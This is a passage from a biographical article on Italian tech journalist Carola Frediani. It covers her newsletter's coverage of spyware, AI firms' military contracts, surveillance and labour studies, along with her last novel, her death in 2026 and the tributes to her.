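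The European Commission commented on the affair on 11 June, saying that any illegal attempt to access the data of journalists or political opponents would be unacceptable, if confirmed. It reminded Italy that the European Media Freedom Act would apply from 8 August 2025. The law bars governments from using spyware on journalists except for an overriding reason of public interest. Frediani relayed other commentators' concern that states could cite national security to get around the ban.

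### AI companies, armies and jobs

Military AI came up repeatedly in the newsletter and on the site, mostly in pieces by other writers. Issue 207 directed readers to an article by Flavio Pintarelli on GuerrediRete.it about how the war in Ukraine had created the conditions for new military AI systems. In issue 212, of 5 October 2025, Frediani herself summarised reporting by The Verge on AI companies' military work. OpenAI had dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service in 2024, and had since signed an agreement with the weapons maker Anduril and a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic, which Frediani described as another company that had staked a great deal on safety, also had a $200 million contract, and had partnered with the data analysis company Palantir to supply its models for American defence and intelligence.

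She then cited a Reuters report that was less flattering to the new defence companies. According to an internal US Army memo from September, a battlefield communications network that Anduril and Palantir were building had "fundamental security" problems. The network was supposed to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with live data.

The October 2025 item describes a short period when the leading AI companies and the Pentagon were drawing closer together. Within five months, Anthropic's position had changed completely. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow any lawful use of its model, Claude, according to *La guerra di Dario*, an issue of the Italian AI and law newsletter Legge Zero. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon gave it until 27 February to accept or lose the $200 million contract and be labelled a supply-chain risk, which would also shut it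 out of other defence work. The Pentagon went ahead with the label, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September 2026, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

In the next item in issue 212, Frediani reported without comment that in late September 2025 Microsoft had cut off some of the cloud services it provided to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. She wrote that the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 had reported that summer that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had opened an internal inquiry and said it had found evidence supporting parts of the story.

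She was equally brief about a study of the American labour market by economists at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, which she took from the Financial Times. They found that since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, generative AI had not affected employment more than earlier technologies had. This contradicted executives who said that AI was already transforming work. In her headline she wrote that AI "is not destroying jobs", which is broader than the finding. The study covered one country and less than three years, and particular occupations could have lost jobs even without disruption across the whole labour market.

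Frediani did express an opinion on policing, joking "What could possibly go wrong?" about a South Carolina police department that was using AI tools to extract and summarise information from suspects' phones. The case involved phones, police and software that might invent things, and so touched on several of her old concerns.

Guerre di Rete continued to cover AI in war into the last months of Frediani's life. In April 2026 it published a long article by Andrea Daniele Signorelli, her partner on the English newsletter, about the military use of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The site's monthly round-up, *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026), quoted the article's warning that once speed becomes the overriding aim, humans are almost in the machine's way.

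### A novel

Venipedia published Frediani's last book, *L'inganno dell'automa* ("The Automaton's Deception"), in September 2025. In issue 212 she called it "my new novel" and told readers that it had just become available from bookshops and online sellers, after first being sold on the publisher's own site. Her description should settle the book's genre, although Bassani lists it among Frediani's books on cybercrime and Il Sole 24 Ore lists it with her earlier books without mentioning that it is fiction. Her other books were journalism or practical guidance.

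### Death and tributes

Frediani died on 3 June 2026 after a long illness. Costantini writes that the newsletter announced her death, while Basili says the Guerre di Rete site did. Basili thought anyone who had known her would agree with the announcement's description of her as the "soul and lifeblood" of the project.

National newspapers and specialist publications published tributes the same day. Il Fatto Quotidiano called her a populariser in a world of nerds in its headline, and one of Italy's leading experts on digital technology and computer security in its opening paragraphs, which are reproduced in Zazoom's *Addio a Carola Frediani una divulgatrice in un mondo di nerd* (2026). Wired Italia said she had never softened her criticism of technology and remembered her contribution to critical debate about it. Dyne.org, a free-software organisation, praised her precision, independence and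 ability to convey the technical, political and human complexity of a story to the public. The professional bodies for journalists in Liguria, her home region, also sent condolences.

Former colleagues similarly told Basili's site, Giornalettismo, that she was precise, took no shortcuts and checked things before she wrote about them. Costantini goes further and credits her with bringing terms such as "cyberwarfare" and "information warfare" into Italian public debate. She certainly helped to explain them, although she had doubts about the first.
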